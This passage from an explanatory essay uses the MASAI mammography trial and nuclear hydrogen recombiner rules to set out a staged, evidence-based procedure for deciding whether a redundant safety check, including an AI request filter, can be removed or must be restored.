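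An interim analysis covered roughly the first 80,000 women. Radiologists made 46,345 readings in the AI group, 44% fewer than the 83,231 in the other group. Springer Medicine quotes the researchers' estimate that this would save one radiologist 4.6 months of work, at 50 readings an hour. Screening found 244 cancers in the AI group and 203 in the other. Over the whole trial, screening detected 29% more cancers in the AI group, according to ICT&Health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026).

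Screening can find more cancers without missing fewer dangerous ones. Some tumours grow so slowly that they would never cause harm, and finding them leads to unnecessary treatment. In the interim analysis, about 25% of the cancers in the AI group were in situ, meaning they had not spread into surrounding tissue, compared with 19% in the other group. That difference could easily be chance, but about half of the 41 extra cancers were in situ, and some of those might never have become dangerous.

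### Interval cancers and missed cases

An interval cancer is one that screening failed to detect and that doctors diagnose between screenings, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. These cancers are diagnosed regardless of what the radiologists or the AI decided, so the count includes cancers that both missed. Comparing the radiologists' decisions with the AI's would leave those out.

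Some interval cancers are new, fast-growing tumours that nobody could have seen at the screening. Random assignment should give both groups about the same number of these, so they don't bias the comparison, but they make a difference in missed cancers harder to detect.

| Result | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
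| Interval cancers at stage T2 or above (mostly larger than 2 cm) | 38 | 48 |
| Share of all cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers had decided in advance to accept AI-supported reading if they could rule out an interval-cancer rate more than 20% higher than with double reading. The observed rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so AI-supported reading narrowly met the criterion. An 18% increase would mean about 32 more interval cancers for every 100,000 women screened.

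Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) described the result as a 12% reduction in interval cancers. The trial did find that difference, but one of this size could easily be due to chance. Gommers and colleagues claim only that the rate was not unacceptably higher, and they present the smaller numbers of invasive and advanced interval cancers as descriptive findings.

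The share of cancers caught rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, a statistically significant increase that could still mislead. The percentages imply that screening found about 340 cancers in the AI group and 260 in the other. If all the extra cancers had been harmless tumours and the number of interval cancers hadn't changed, the share caught would still have risen to about 78%. The interval-cancer rate is a better measure because finding harmless tumours doesn't lower it.

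### What the trial does not cover

Like Anthropic's test of approval prompts in Claude Code, MASAI compared a human check with a replacement. No group had its scans read by just one radiologist without AI, so the trial doesn't support dropping the second reader without a replacement. It also doesn't separate the effect of the risk scores from that of the marks on the images. A programme that used the scores to save work but turned off the marks would be using a system the trial didn't test.

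Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast radiologist in Barcelona who commented for Science Media Centre Spain, praised the trial's size and design but noted that it took place in one country, with one AI system and one type of mammography machine. The radiologists were moderately to highly experienced, and less experienced ones might rely more on the AI's marks. The researchers also didn't collect data on race or ethnicity, or measure cost-effectiveness or long-term outcomes.

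These are good reasons for other countries to run their own tests before adopting the approach, and for Sweden to test again if the supplier changes the software. They don't undermine the result for the system the researchers tested. Two years is long enough to count interval cancers but too short to show whether fewer women die.

### A staged procedure for removing a check

The two cases suggest a procedure that a team could adapt to other checks. It starts with steps that expose nobody to extra danger, and the team should continue only if the results so far favour removal.

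| Step | What it can detect | Main cost | When it is impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. State the hazard that B was for | A check aimed at the wrong hazard, or at one that has gone | Staff time | Nobody knows and no records survive |
| 2. Test B and the remaining checks with seeded cases | What each check misses | Building realistic cases | Nobody can imitate the hazard safely |
| 3. Test removing several checks together | Checks that cover for each other | Testing many combinations | There is no copy or good model of the system |
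| 4. Run B in shadow | B's unique catches among real cases | Running B and reviewing its flags, plus any harm it no longer stops | A miss would do irreversible harm |
| 5. Set conditions for restoring B | Later changes that make B necessary again | Continued monitoring and testing | Nothing measurable gives a warning |
| 6. Withdraw B for a random share | The overall effect, including changes in behaviour | Extra harm in the group without B | The harm is too rare to count or too serious to risk |
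| 7. Keep the means to restore B | Whether B would still work | Maintenance and training | Removal destroys B |

The first step, finding out why the check exists, takes little work and can change the decision. Regulatory Guide 1.174 tells plants to consider the original reason for each requirement they want to change. Recombiners were required to handle hydrogen from an accident in which 5% of the fuel casing reacted. Once that was in writing, anyone could compare it with the 45% that reacted at Three Mile Island. If a team can't find out why B exists, it can look at what B has blocked, but this won't reveal a rare hazard that hasn't yet occurred.

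The seeded test should include the kinds of hazards identified in the first step, under the worst conditions in which B is supposed to work. Testers can plant fake attacks in software, but they can't cause a meltdown in a working reactor to test a recombiner, so the commission used experiments and computer models. Its conclusion depends on how well those represent a real accident.

In the third step, the team tests what would happen if A were also out of service, or if the team removed another check next year. The tests should account for any checks already removed, because each removal may have looked harmless on its own. A software team can try the combinations in a copy of the system, but a nuclear plant has to calculate them because it can't disable several safety systems at once while the reactor is running.

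### Shadow running

Shadow running removes B's protection while keeping its records. In the two-check example with independent failures, nine more harmful requests would get through each month. B would still flag them, so someone who reviewed the flags quickly might be able to recall a fraudulent payment or suspend an account, but they couldn't recall instructions for making a weapon.

If the harm is irreversible, the team can leave B in control and record what A would have decided about each request that B blocked. This gives nearly the same information about what only B catches, without exposing anyone to the harm. It doesn't show how attackers or human reviewers would behave if B stopped blocking requests.

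Either version should run long enough to include the conditions in which B is most likely to matter, such as a seasonal peak in fraud. The team may want to stop early because it saves no money during this step.

### Conditions for restoring the check

The team should decide what would make it restore B before it withdraws B from anyone. Afterwards, people who argued for the removal may be reluctant to admit it was a mistake, and the standard for bringing a measure back can be higher than the standard for removing it, as the American nuclear rules show.

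The conditions for restoring B can include measurements as well as events such as a model update. Suppose the team runs 300 seeded attacks against A every month and expects it to miss about 30. The team could agree to restore B if A misses 45 or more. If A hasn't changed, this will happen by chance less than 1% of the time. If A's miss rate has doubled to 20%, the test will detect the change about 99% of the time.

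One person should have the authority to restore B without first having to convince others that the change is real. A false alarm means running a check that the team may not need for a few weeks, which is usually much less harmful than leaving users unprotected during an investigation.

### Random withdrawal

MASAI is a good model for the sixth step because the researchers assigned participants to groups at random, set an acceptable limit in advance and used an outcome that didn't depend on either group's readers. A software team needs a similarly independent measure, such as customer complaints or fraud losses, to find harmful requests that every check missed.

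Suppose the team removes B from a random 10% of accounts for six months. Those accounts send about 60 harmful requests, and A misses 6. The other accounts send about 540, and if the two checks fail independently, 5 or 6 get past both. If B made no difference, only about one of the 11 or 12 missed requests would come from the smaller group, so six would be strong evidence for keeping B. The trial would let through about five harmful requests that B would have stopped.

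Showing that B adds nothing is harder. If A and B miss the same requests, the team would expect 6 misses in the smaller group and 54 in the larger. The miss rates would be equal, but the 95% confidence interval would still include a rate more than twice as high without B. In MASAI, about 175 interval cancers were only just enough to rule out a 20% increase.

The team should randomize by account rather than by request. If B were absent for a random 10% of requests, an attacker who tried the same request ten times would have a 65% chance of avoiding B at least once. Determined attackers could still open several accounts, which would make B look less useful than it is. And if the trial is secret, it won't measure how many people B deters.

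### Keeping the means to restore a check

A software team can leave B installed and switch it on for an hour each month to repeat the seeded test.

Equipment and skills are harder to keep. To keep a disconnected safety device ready for use, a plant would have to go on maintaining it, which might cancel most of the saving. If Swedish hospitals adopt AI-supported reading and train fewer radiologists as a result, they may be unable to return to double reading for years, even if a software update makes the AI worse. They could remove the second reading gradually and wait for results before reducing trainee numbers.

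### Harms that no trial can count

MASAI needed more than 100,000 women to study an outcome that affected fewer than 2 in 1,000. If the outcome were 1,000 times rarer, a trial with the same precision would need more than 100 million people. For a reactor accident or an engineered pandemic, the team would probably count no events in either group, whether or not B was necessary.

Even a large enough trial could also be unethical. In MASAI, at least one radiologist still read every mammogram, and earlier studies had given good reason to think the new approach would work. Turning off a biological weapons filter for a random tenth of the public would be much harder to justify, because one miss could kill people who had never used the service.

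For harms like these, the team should stop before it removes B's protection from anyone, including through shadow running. It can still complete the first three steps and record the other checks' decisions while B stays in control. If the results show B catches nothing the others miss, the team also needs an explanation of why that will remain true in conditions it hasn't tested. The commission had such an explanation for recombiners, based on how much hydrogen an accident produces and how much a containment can withstand. Without an explanation of that quality, the team should keep B, or run a better check alongside it until there is enough evidence to replace B.
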